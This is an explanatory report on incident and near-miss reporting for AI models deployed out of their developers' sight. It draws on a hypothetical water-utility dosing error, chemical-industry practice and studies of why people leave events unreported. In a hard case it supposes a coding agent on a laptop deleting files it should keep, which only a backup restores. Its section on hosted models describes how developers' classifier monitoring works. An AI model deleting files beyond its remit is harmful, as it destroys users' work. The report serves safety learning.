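# Incident reporting for AI models that run where their developers cannot see them

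## Why a model's developer may never learn that it failed

Incident reporting means reporting harm or near misses caused by a product or process to someone who can act on the report. Aviation, medicine and the chemical industry have relied on it for decades, but it is new in artificial intelligence. It is easiest to picture for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, since every question and answer passes through them. Many AI models run elsewhere, such as on a hospital's server, a factory's controller or a private laptop, and the developer may not find out when one of them fails.

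The *developer* is the organisation that trained and released a model. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts it to use under its own authority, and the user is the person who interacts with it, who may also be the deployer. *Local deployment* means running a model on hardware that the developer neither operates nor observes. Much of it relies on *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. A *downstream modifier* often changes the model before it reaches the deployer, for example by compressing it or fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data). *Telemetry* is data about use and errors that software sends automatically to its maker. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm.

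In a hypothetical case, a water utility downloads an open-weight model and pays a contractor to fine-tune it on treatment manuals and old dosing records. The utility runs the model on a server in its own building, and operators use it to help decide how much chlorine to add. One night it gives a dose of 20 milligrams per litre when the right dose is 2. The operator, who has dosed this water for years, sees that the figure is absurd, enters 2 and carries on with the shift. Nobody is harmed, so the event is a near miss. The developer doesn't find out about it, and neither do the contractor or any other utilities running the same model.

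The operator's catch can protect anyone else only if someone notices the failure, reports it, gets the report to a person who can use it, analyses the cause, fixes the model or the way people use it, and tells others who run the same model. This sequence is the learning loop. At the utility, the operator noticed the failure, but nobody reported it.

### When the developer runs the model itself

A developer that hosts its own model can log the model's inputs and outputs, within the limits of its privacy terms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of automatic checks that developers add to this logging. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen requests and answers as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Periodic reviews of the logs look for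 patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

Account data makes the logs far more useful, as OpenAI found after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and when OpenAI began counting its verbal tics, it found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company later compared the word's frequency across user settings. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". This led OpenAI's researchers to a training reward that favoured creature words, and they removed the reward. To find the cause, OpenAI needed complaints, searchable conversations and a record of each user's settings. A misplaced decimal point in chlorine advice could have just as obscure an origin in training, but nobody has all the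 utilities' conversations to search.

Users also reveal failures without meaning to report them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to read past conversations, where users' settings permit it, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user had asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted entire rows. Because the request was ambiguous, the code alone did not show that this was a mistake. It became clear only when the user ran the macro and returned, annoyed, to say that all the data had gone. The utility's operator might type a similar complaint into the chlorine system, but it would stay on the utility's disk, where the developer would not see it.

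Developers who host their own models can miss failures too. In March and April 2026, three separate changes degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that the company at first struggled to distinguish reports of the problem from users' usual complaints, and that neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the faults. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback through the tool or posted reproducible examples online with making the fixes possible. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure may not apply to bad advice from a model. Still, it suggests that a developer who loses automated monitoring loses a large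 source of warnings and then depends on reports from people who may have no feedback button.

### What disappears when the model runs elsewhere

Visibility fades by degrees. The table gives the usual position for six arrangements, though contracts and settings can shift any of them.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the deployer can see | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
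| Developer-hosted service | Requests, answers, account data and complaints, as far as its privacy terms allow | Its own traffic and its staff's complaints, but not the changes the developer makes behind the service | The conversation, usually with a feedback button |
| Model served by a cloud company | Little or none of the content, depending on the cloud company's policy | Its own traffic and settings | The conversation, plus any feedback route the deployer has built |
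| Licensed on-premises copy | Whatever the contract obliges the customer to send, plus support requests | Everything it chooses to log | The conversation, and perhaps a help desk |
| Downloaded open weights | Download counts, modified versions that people publish, public complaints | Everything it chooses to log, but little about how the developer trained the model | The conversation, often without knowing which model produced it |
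| On-device model | Any telemetry that the app's maker collects and passes on | Often the same person as the user; a company that ships the app may see version and crash data | The conversation and whatever the app saves on the device |
| Isolated network | Nothing, unless someone carries it out | Everything it logs inside the network | The conversation, which site rules may forbid copying out |

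The last column barely changes because the person using the model sees the bad answer under every arrangement. The arrangements differ in whether anyone further up the chain can see it too.

In the second row, a cloud company serves the model from a large, connected data centre, but its data policies can still keep the developer from seeing how the model is used. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its two successors. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS therefore keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but Anthropic does not receive them. For most OpenAI models,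 AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models even from that. Under an earlier wording of *Data retention*, certain models were available only to customers who let AWS share their data with the developer. AWS still lists that setting but now labels it legacy and shares nothing under it.

Downloaded weights come with no such clause to change. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, judge that monitoring usage logs is "not currently technically feasible" for developers of open models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these developers can instead study abuse of comparable hosted models and infer that the same happens with the downloaded ones, examine modified versions that people post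 publicly, and join schemes for sharing early warnings.

In the chlorine case, the operator was not abusing the model, so patterns of abuse elsewhere would not reveal the error. The utility never published its fine-tuned version, so nobody outside can examine it. A shared warning scheme would help only if someone at the utility sent a warning, which would itself be incident reporting.

Even when a user is willing to report a failure, the report must pass through several people. Pratt and Tanjaya describe a user who must document the problem and tell the application's developer, who verifies it and passes it to the model's developer, who may then have to analyse the model. Open-weight models tend to add steps because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, they more often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across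 borders. At the utility, the operator would tell a supervisor, the supervisor would tell the contractor, and the contractor would have to work out whether the fault lay in its own fine-tuning or in the original model. If it lay in the original, everyone who built on that model has the fault too, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, downstream developers inherit a model's flaws along with its abilities.

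Developers' published policies offer little help at the far end of this chain. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, while only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explicitly described a means of attributing downstream use or output. Meta, which has released the weights of its Llama models for years, had no explicit entry in any category. (Companies may do more in private than they publish.)

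Some software for running models locally does send data to its makers. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, vLLM, a program for serving models on one's own hardware, sends details of the processor, the software version and the model's architecture unless the deployer switches this off. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a similar server program that sends a signal when it starts, when it stops and every 15 minutes in between, but only when it runs inside a software container. Ollama, an application for running models on a personal computer, may collect version numbers and request counts under Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026). The maker of LM Studio, a rival application, receives only update checks and model searches or downloads when people use it purely on their own machines (LM Studio, 2026).

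"No telemetry" is therefore a matter of degree. In all four programs, the data go to the software's maker, which is usually a different organisation from the model's developer, and leave out the prompts and answers of local use. On the night of the chlorine advice, a signal every 15 minutes would have shown that the server was working normally.

### Why the chemical industry is the comparison

A chemical, like a downloaded model, is used on other people's premises, out of its maker's sight. Buyers dilute it, mix it with other things and use it for purposes the maker did not have in mind. The chemical industry has two ways of learning from failures that makers do not see. Plant operators report accidents to a public body, and users who discover a hazard in a product report it to the company that made it.

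The water utility already has two channels for reporting problems with its chlorine. It has an authority to notify if a storage tank leaks badly enough, and a supplier to call if a delivery behaves in a way that the safety documents do not mention. It still lacks both channels for its AI model, and needs them to report harm done on site to a regulator and flaws in the product to the developer.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Of these, pesticides look more like local AI than aviation does. The Federal Aviation Administration alone has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and other staff, but such programmes suit an industry whose members an agency can identify in advance. Pesticides spread through complicated distribution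 chains and can injure people far from the field, so their reporting network has grown to include farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal and international bodies. Wei and Heim think that AI's distribution chains could become at least as complicated. A network of that size is hard to run, but a product so widely distributed may need that many ways to report incidents.

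The comparison with chemical plants has limits. Plants are few and fixed, so an inspector can keep a list and visit them, but nobody has a list of the machines that run a given open-weight model, and a copy disappears when someone deletes a folder.

The smoke and casualties from a plant explosion bring the fire brigade whether or not the operator files a report, whereas a wrong dose on a screen looks exactly like a right one. The contrast is weaker for products, because slow poisoning can also pass unnoticed. This is one reason to include doctors and poison centres in the network.

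Governments know who operates plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances, because doing so generally requires a permit or registration. Stein and Dunlop write in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that in most cases governments do not know whether courts or utility companies are using AI at all. A regulator may have detailed records of the invented utility's chlorine store and no record of its model.

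Finally, model files can be copied, unlike chemicals. A supplier that ships a bad batch of a chemical knows how much it made and who bought it first, and the batch shrinks as people use it. Anyone with a model file can copy it at almost no cost without telling anyone, so the developer has no customer list to use in a recall. But copying also makes a report more useful, because every unmodified copy has the same flaw. If the chlorine error began in the original weights, the operator's report of one bad figure is evidence about all of those copies.

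## Incidents, near misses, hazards and flaws

If the operator at the water utility had reported the advice to use a tenfold chlorine dose, whether it counted as an AI incident would have depended on the definition used. The 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. None of these happened at the utility, so the event doesn't meet that definition. It would qualify for the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit, which accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event".

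The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also takes events that only might have caused harm, but its definition covers only an event that "becomes public". For models that run out of their developers' sight, this condition may matter more than whether the event caused harm. The definition would exclude an error that only one operator saw, as well as a real overdose that the utility kept quiet.

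Loose definitions of an incident make the two databases hard to compare, so the difference in their totals is very weak evidence of how often AI goes wrong. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reported 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 905 in AIAAIC. AIAAIC's entries included a report that OpenAI had scraped YouTube to train GPT-4, which is an incident under some definitions but not others. Another entry, about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions, does not meet an earlier version of the OECD's definition.

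Chemical companies call an event without harm a "near miss", though they don't all apply the term to the same things. JOIFF, in *Near-misses predict future incidents*, reprints a definition from the glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. It defines a near miss as "an unplanned sequence of events that could have caused harm or loss" if conditions had been different or the sequence had continued. But the examples in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin of the same title (2026) include an instrument out of calibration and an outdated operating procedure. Nothing has happened in either example, and Pulkkinen and co-authors would call these "safety observations" and keep "near miss" for events.

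### Events, conditions and properties

An *incident* involves actual harm. A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if something or someone had not stopped it. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a pump control at the utility that accepts any dose an operator types in. A *flaw* is a reproducible property of a model or system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. The flaw at the utility is whatever in the model's weights makes it misplace a decimal point.

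Incidents and near misses happen at a particular time, while hazards and flaws persist until someone removes them. A hazard is usually specific to one site, but a flaw in a model is copied along with the model file. A utility that puts an upper limit on its pump control protects only its own customers, whereas a developer that corrects the weights can protect the customers of every utility that installs the new version.

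Other writers use these words differently. In *FLARE-AI*, which presents a common form for reporting problems with AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "flaw" as their broadest category, covering any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They note that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability" for much the same thing. In *Opportunities to Enhance Barrier Management Through Incident Analysis*, Verschoor and Zitman (2019) use "hazard" for a normal operation that is still under control, such as storing hydrocarbons. By their definition, the utility's hazard would be the chlorine, and bad advice from a model would be one of the threats that could lead to a loss of control.

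*Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) uses the term "accident pathogen" for an adverse condition that lies dormant until something else triggers it. Its example is a failed emergency power system at a nuclear plant, which has no effect until the main supply also fails. A flaw in downloaded model weights fits this description well.

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on a clear disaster. They part company on cases such as these.

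| Case | OECD definition | AI Incident Database | Process-safety glossary | Terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator catches the chlorine advice | Not an incident | Incident, as near harm | Near miss | Near miss |
| A coding agent on a laptop deletes files, and a backup restores them | Arguable | Incident | Near miss, or a loss if work stopped | Small incident and near miss |
| A compressed model errs in a test where the original does not | Not an incident | Probably not an incident | Not a near miss | Flaw in the compressed version |
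| One flaw harms people at a thousand installations | Incident, number unclear | Incident, number unclear | A thousand events | A thousand incidents, one flaw |

Whether the chlorine case was a near miss is disputable. The full accident would have had four steps. The operator would have received the wrong figure and entered it, the pump would have delivered that dose, and people would have drunk the water. Gnoni and Saleh reserve the strict sense of "near miss" for a sequence that stops close to its end and call one that stops earlier an accident precursor, though they admit that the line is partly subjective. The operator stopped this sequence at its first step, so by the strict definition it was only a precursor. If the operator had entered 20 and an alarm had then shut off the pump, it would clearly have been a near miss.

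*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) adds another complication by defining near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. The operator's experience was not chance, but it may well have been chance that the rota put this operator on duty that night rather than someone hired last month. AIChE's (2018) advice to plant workers avoids the difficulty by counting the successful activation of any safety device as a near miss, on the grounds that the device might have failed. That is probably the better rule for AI advice, because the person reading it is less reliable than a valve and is often the only safety device.

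The deleted files are awkward for a different reason. If the backup took three hours to restore, someone lost three hours of work, which is a small harm. The same event was also a near miss for a much larger harm, the permanent loss of the files. A form that makes the reporter tick one box will record the lost afternoon and drop the more useful information, which is that the agent deletes things it should keep and that only the backup prevented a disaster. (Legal definitions can turn on this too: for infrastructure, the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires a disruption that is both serious and irreversible.)

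A compressed model can have flaws that the original does not. Compression commonly stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and this can change some of its answers. If a user reports an error in the compressed version, the developer may run the same question on the original, find nothing wrong and close the report, while the flaw still affects everyone who downloaded the compressed version. A report that gives only the model's name will therefore lead people to examine the wrong file.

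Sidhu and colleagues list harm spread across many deployments of one model among the field's open problems. Much of the difficulty goes away if the records keep events and flaws separate and link each event to the flaw behind it. A thousand incidents caused by one flaw should then count as a thousand incidents when measuring how much harm the model has done, but as one flaw when deciding what to repair.

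Raw counts of events can mislead. If one model errs at 1,000 of its 10,000 installations and another at 50 of its 100, the first has twenty times as many incidents but a failure rate of 10%, compared with 50% for the second. Nobody can calculate this rate for downloaded weights, because nobody knows how many copies are running.

### What a flaw report can leave out

An incident report from a private site is awkward to share because it describes what the organisation was doing, when, and with what data. A flaw report can omit nearly all of that, since anyone with the same model file can look for the flaw in it. The utility's contractor could invent a reservoir, make up its flow and water quality, ask the model for a dose and check whether the answer is again ten times too high. If it is, the report needs little more than the exact model version, its settings and the invented question. The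 developer can then reproduce the error on its own copy without learning anything about the utility's water, customers or staff. A chemical supplier could run the equivalent test only if it had kept a sample from the same batch.

This method can miss the error. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the chlorine error occurs in one of every 200 runs on average, a developer who tries the question five times has a 97.5% chance (0.995⁵) of not seeing it. The error may also depend on text the operator had pasted in, such as old dosing records, in which case an invented question may never reproduce it.

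Fine-tuning is a further problem because the developer has no copy of the utility's version. The contractor would have to repeat the test on the original download to find out whether its fine-tuning caused the error.

A flaw report also does not describe the flaw's consequences. It can establish that a model sometimes recommends ten times too much chlorine, but not whether anyone has followed the recommendation or, if not, what stopped them. Learning this requires reports of actual events, including those that caused no harm.

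### Why collect events that hurt nobody?

Sidhu and colleagues write that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses like those in older high-hazard industries. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, thinks it should have one, because existing catalogues rely on media reports of incidents, and cataloguing those does not prevent the next one. The usual argument for near-miss reporting is that near misses share their causes with accidents, that they happen far more often, and that people can learn from them with less loss, but all three premises are open to challenge.

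The belief that accidents, near misses and everyday unsafe acts share causes is called the *iceberg model*, in which accidents are the visible tip and the rest is the mass under the water. Verschoor and Zitman, who work for a company that sells near-miss software, defend it with research from construction, aviation, railways and oil and gas, which they read as showing that more near-miss reporting leads to fewer injuries. The research also fits another explanation, in which managers who start to take safety seriously get more reports and fewer injuries at the same time, without the reports causing the improvement.

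James Reason, a psychologist who studied organisational accidents, objected to near-miss reporting in 1991. According to Verschoor and Zitman, he argued that near misses reveal only the last steps of a long causal chain, so the information is too noisy and comes too late, and that auditors should examine management decisions instead. Tjerk van der Schaaf, whose simplified version of the iceberg Verschoor and Zitman use, conceded that a reporting system would never be enough by itself.

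A more basic problem is that some near misses could never have become a catastrophe. *Major Accident Prevention* (Cermelli, Pettinato and colleagues, 2019) cites British accident statistics as evidence of this. A worker who trips over a hose and a tower that fills too high can both produce near-miss reports, but even many reports about hoses will not make the tower safer.

The premise that near misses and accidents share causes is stronger for copies of a model than for chemical plants. A near miss at one refinery and an explosion at another have, at best, similar causes. If two utilities run the same unmodified weights, an error that one operator catches and an error that another acts on can come from the same flaw. The conditions around the model still differ, including who is on shift, what the pump control accepts, and whether an alarm works. A near miss is therefore good evidence about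 the flaw but much weaker evidence about whether anyone else will come to harm.

Near misses are almost certainly more frequent than accidents, but how much more frequent depends heavily on how each is defined. Verschoor and Zitman quote van der Schaaf's estimate that near misses occur 10 to 100 times as often as accidents. Cermelli and colleagues cite a British ratio of 1:7:189, from the most serious events to the least, and an American ratio of 1:500:1,000:43,500:450,000 for deaths, lost-workday cases, recordable injuries, first-aid cases and events without injury. On the American figures, there are 450,000 near misses per accident if "accident" means a death, 900 if it means a lost-workday case and 450 if it means a recordable injury. Widening "near miss" to include the uncalibrated instruments mentioned by AIChE would raise these ratios further.

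Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, and it would be easy to produce a meaningless one by counting every corrected error as a near miss. If a user correcting a misspelt street name counted, there would be millions of near misses a day, and the chlorine report would be hard to find among them. The near-miss systems that Gnoni and Saleh describe therefore have a stage for setting priorities before anyone analyses causes, because analysts are always in short supply.

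People can learn from a near miss without anyone dying, but they have to recognise the lesson, and Dillon and Tinsley found that they often don't. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and only the manager who failed got clearly different ratings. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

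Feeling safer after a near miss might be reasonable when the near miss is evidence that the safeguards work, as it sometimes is. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this explained people's reactions, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) attribute the effect to how people interpret near misses. People underestimate the danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more willing to take precautions when they think of it as one that almost did. The first interpretation is much more common, according to *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists.

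None of these experiments involved AI, but a similar effect could occur at the water utility. The operator might conclude that the model is unreliable, or that an experienced operator will always notice its errors. The second conclusion would be a mistake, because a dose of 20 milligrams per litre is easy to notice only because it is absurd. Catching it is no evidence that anyone would notice if the same model sometimes recommended 3 when the right answer was 2.

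Organisations can correct for this to some extent. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a paper from a process-safety conference, recommends working out which safeguards stopped the event and judging it by the full range of outcomes that could have followed, including the unlikely and severe ones. Leadership also seems to matter. Design World describes later research at NASA, co-authored by the business professor Peter Madsen, in which people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and when the project's significance was clear to them.

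### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours with no flow out of the bottom. A faulty instrument gave them a false reading of the level. The tower overflowed into a drum whose stack opened straight into the air, and the escaping vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

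The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) documents eight earlier serious incidents involving the same drum, between 1994 and 2004. Six of them produced a flammable cloud at or near ground level, which could have exploded if it had met a spark or flame, and two involved fires. Three of the eight were in no BP database at all. BP recorded the other five as environmental releases. Only two of the eight led to an investigation as safety incidents. (Another chapter of the same report puts the number of investigations at three, without specifying what kind.)

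So the company did have records of most of these events, but under a heading, "environmental release", that made them look minor. The heading accurately described what had happened but left out what had nearly happened, just as "three hours of lost work" would for the deleted files. One of the eight, in February 1994, closely resembled the later accident. Another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty instrument misled the operators, and vapour poured from the same stack. The iceberg model's claim about shared causes holds up well for these two events, at least.

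Smaller warnings were even more common. In the five years before the explosion, the level in the tower rose above the range of its instrument in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this. BP had a computer programme for recording departures from safe limits, but it did not record high levels in this tower because nobody had set an upper limit. Nobody had activated the feature that would have sent such reports to managers, either.

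Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests one reason a startup that ended well would have looked like a success. The Board's explanation gives more weight to fear of blame and to what BP chose to measure. Managers tracked injury rates and rewarded low ones, but these rates mostly reflect falls and other everyday accidents. Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

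Texas City is good evidence that near misses can give warning of an accident, but much poorer evidence of how often an accident follows, because the Board was looking back from a disaster. Other refineries may have had eight similar releases and never an explosion, and nobody would have written a report of several hundred pages about them.

AIChE tells plant workers not to assume that shift logs and instrument records will alert management to a near miss, because plants generate so much data that people may overlook the event. The water utility could make the same mistake with its model. Its server may well have saved the advice to add 20 milligrams per litre, but nothing distinguishes that entry from the others unless someone has decided what dose counts as an error.

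## Who notices a failure, and which failures go unrecorded

Server logs don't flag a wrong dose, so a person usually has to report a failure for it to be recorded, and the operator at the water utility kept quiet. Fear of punishment, the obvious explanation for such silence, doesn't explain what happened at a Dutch chemical plant where people had little to fear.

### Thirty-three mistakes at a Dutch plant

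The plant had 200 employees and a near-miss reporting system that had been running for about seven years. The system guaranteed that nobody would suffer for filing a report. Employees and contractors sent in two reports a day on average, covering minor damage, dangerous situations and large numbers of near misses. But a reanalysis of 50 of these reports found very few in which operators described their own mistakes.

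To find out why, van der Schaaf and Kanse (*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, 2004) asked everyone on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a diary for 15 working days, and 21 of the 24 operators did so. Each time they realised they had made an error and recovered from it, they filled in a short confidential form that stayed outside the plant's own system. They described the error, what it could have led to, who had discovered it and how they had put it right. They also said whether they would normally have reported it and why, without a list of reasons to choose from.

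The operators recorded 33 recoveries and would have reported three of them. They gave reasons for not reporting 25 of the other 30. Two coders identified 32 reasons in these answers and sorted them into six categories, with none in the category for being afraid or ashamed. Operators wrote that the mistake had had no consequences, that they had corrected it themselves, that the confusing situation was already known, or that the system was not meant for this kind of event. They also mentioned being too busy.

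The operators judged that, on average, these errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported. But at most five of the 33 recoveries left any trace, such as a short delay. Of the 50 reports from the plant's own system, 20 involved minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had persisted for a significant time before anyone corrected it. People seem to have reported events that left something to repair or explain, and the utility operator's entry of 2 instead of 20 did not.

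The diaries covered five morning, five afternoon and five night shifts, or five full days of operation. If the other crews made errors at the same rate, operators were recovering from roughly six or seven of their own mistakes a day, while the system received two reports a day of all kinds. The true number would be higher, since three operators kept no diary and nobody can write down an error they haven't noticed.

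Fear still matters. It contributed to the silence at Texas City, and it appears throughout the earlier research that van der Schaaf and Kanse reviewed, along with the belief that managers will do nothing, the acceptance of risk as part of the job, and the effort of filling in a form. But the Dutch plant had already dealt with punishment, and its operators would still have left about nine in ten of their recoveries unreported. When people believe that an event holds no lesson, protecting them from punishment is not enough, and someone also has to explain what the reports are for. An operator who knows that other utilities run the same model has a reason to write up a dose that never reached the pump, even though it did not affect tonight's water.

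The study was small, and it relied on what people said they would have done. Someone ashamed of a mistake might also have left it out of the diary. The study covered only operators' own errors, and staff at the plant reported other kinds of failure freely. The wrong dose came from a model, so the utility's operator might be readier to report it. But the lack of harm is as good an excuse for ignoring a machine's error as for ignoring one's own, and it isn't always clear which of the two was at fault. An operator who gets an absurd answer may suspect that the question was badly worded, or may not have had permission to ask the model about dosing.

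### When the report is about a colleague

A model's error often results partly from people's work, and reporting it could embarrass them. At the utility, a manager chose the model, a contractor fine-tuned it, and a colleague may have pasted in the records that led to the error.

In *Risky Information* (1998), the sociologist Peter Mascini studied how such relationships affect what people write. He analysed 208 reports that employees of a large factory had written about accidents and near-accidents between 1990 and 1995. He chose only reports in which the writer blamed or excused someone, and scored how harsh each judgement was. A harsh report accused someone outright, dramatised the consequences, attributed the event to human error and proposed measures to stop people from repeating it.

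Writers were mildest about people in their own unit and harshest about people outside their department. Together, working distance, relative rank and whether the event had done damage accounted for just over 40% of the variation in harshness. In one case, a worker cut himself on broken glass while searching through a scrap box. A supervisor wrote that the light was poor and that the man could not have expected glass to be there. A more senior employee wrote that searching through scrap boxes was against the rules. The two accounts suggest different causes, and probably different remedies.

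Closeness may also affect whether people pass judgement at all. Of the judgements about people in the report writer's own unit, 39% concerned events that had done no damage, compared with 86% for the most distant colleagues. Mascini suggests that damage forces people to explain what happened, whereas after a near-accident they can quietly let a close colleague off. That is plausible, but he had only the reports people filed. Employees may have seen more harmless rule-breaking by outsiders, such as contractors driving too fast on the site.

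Only 16 of 194 judgements concerned someone of higher rank than the writer, so failures may go unreported when the faulty model is a project that a manager favours.

Stronger evidence of missing reports comes from aviation. Mascini cites research by Michal Tamuz, which found that pilots reported significantly more near-accidents after on-board computers began to log their deviations from the rules. The gap in reporting also widened between deviations that the computers logged and those they did not. The reporting rules protected pilots from being held responsible for incidents they reported, so they had reason to report anything the computer would reveal anyway. Unless flying had suddenly become more dangerous, pilots had previously failed to report many of these events.

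The utility's server log could have a similar effect on its operators if they knew that a supervisor regularly compared the model's advice with the doses they entered. The log would not put the same pressure on the utility itself, which holds the only copy. Companies have their own reasons for keeping quiet, as *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) found in examining a French chemical plant that had failed to report to its regulator.

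People may be more willing to blame a language model than a colleague, since blaming a model doesn't strain a working relationship. That could make reports more frequent but less accurate. A report might state that the model recommended ten times too much chlorine and leave out that a colleague had given it records from another reservoir. The developer would then look for a fault in the model's weights, although the error was in the input.

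### Seven places to lose an event

Even a frank and accurate report is only one step towards a repair. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) presents a seven-stage framework, drawn from more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. The stages are the six steps of the learning loop, from noticing a failure to telling others, plus a final check that the solution is in place. Someone also ranks each event's importance before sending it to the right people.

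Losses at each stage multiply. If every stage passes 80% of the events that reach it, the share that survives all seven is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

So a site that does each job fairly well still loses about four events in five. If each stage passed 90% of events, 48% would get through every stage. Each stage would have to pass about 91% for half to get through. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation treats all events alike. In practice, a frightening event would probably get through every stage, and most of the lost events would be ones that looked minor.

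In the diary study, operators would have reported three of 33 recoveries, so the reporting stage passed about 9%. If each of the other six stages passed 80%, only 2.4% of recoveries would lead to a completed repair. Raising all six to 100% would increase that figure to 9%, while raising reporting alone to 80% would increase it to 21%. A plant in this position would gain more from persuading its operators to report recoveries than from hiring better analysts.

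At a chemical plant, all seven stages can take place on one site. For a downloaded model, they are usually spread over several organisations, none of which can tell how many events the others miss or fail to pass on. The developer could have excellent engineers for the last four stages but receive no reports for them to work on.

### Recognising bad advice

The first stage, recognition, is hard even for companies that monitor their own services closely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. These people included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers.

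Part of the difference is because these services are new. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from older products. They had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 for other services. Better monitoring may have narrowed the gap since 2024.

One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor would miss a model recommending 20 milligrams per litre instead of 2, because the call itself succeeded. Chen and colleagues call such cases "invalid inference", a category that also includes faulty content filters. This category made up 14.5% of the severe incidents they studied in depth, and they note that users often identify these cases.

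Only 6.6% of reports from people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But engineers had to pass 14.3% of the reports from people on to another team, compared with about 9% of the alerts, and the reports from people took longer to resolve. A monitor's alert often includes the name of the failing service and a link to instructions for fixing it, while a customer may know only that the answers have become strange. These figures exclude incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

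The water utility has no team of engineers watching its model. Its server may have a monitor for crashes and failed calls, but only a person would notice a wrong answer, and only if they knew enough to recognize it. The operator had enough experience to reject an absurd figure. Someone who consults a model because they don't know the subject will have trouble catching its errors, and such people probably make up a large share of its users. Seeing the results of a wrong answer can make up for a lack of expertise, as it did for the ChatGPT user whose macro deleted entire rows. But the results often appear late or not at all, as they might if a model recommended slightly too little chlorine every day.

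Users who do spot an error may not know which model made it. The operator's screen might show only the name "Dosing Assistant", and the contractor might have replaced the model in the last update without changing that name. The operator also may not know where to send a report. The contractor's number may be on a sticker on the server, but the developer's name may appear only in a licence file that no operator has opened.

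Users can't be expected to work out the cause, either. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output. In some of Microsoft's incidents, worn-out graphics processors turned answers into gibberish. If that happened on the utility's server, the fault would not be in the model's weights. An operator's most useful record is of what was asked, what came back and what the answer should have been. Someone with access to the machine can then diagnose the cause.

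### Counts that depend on who sends data

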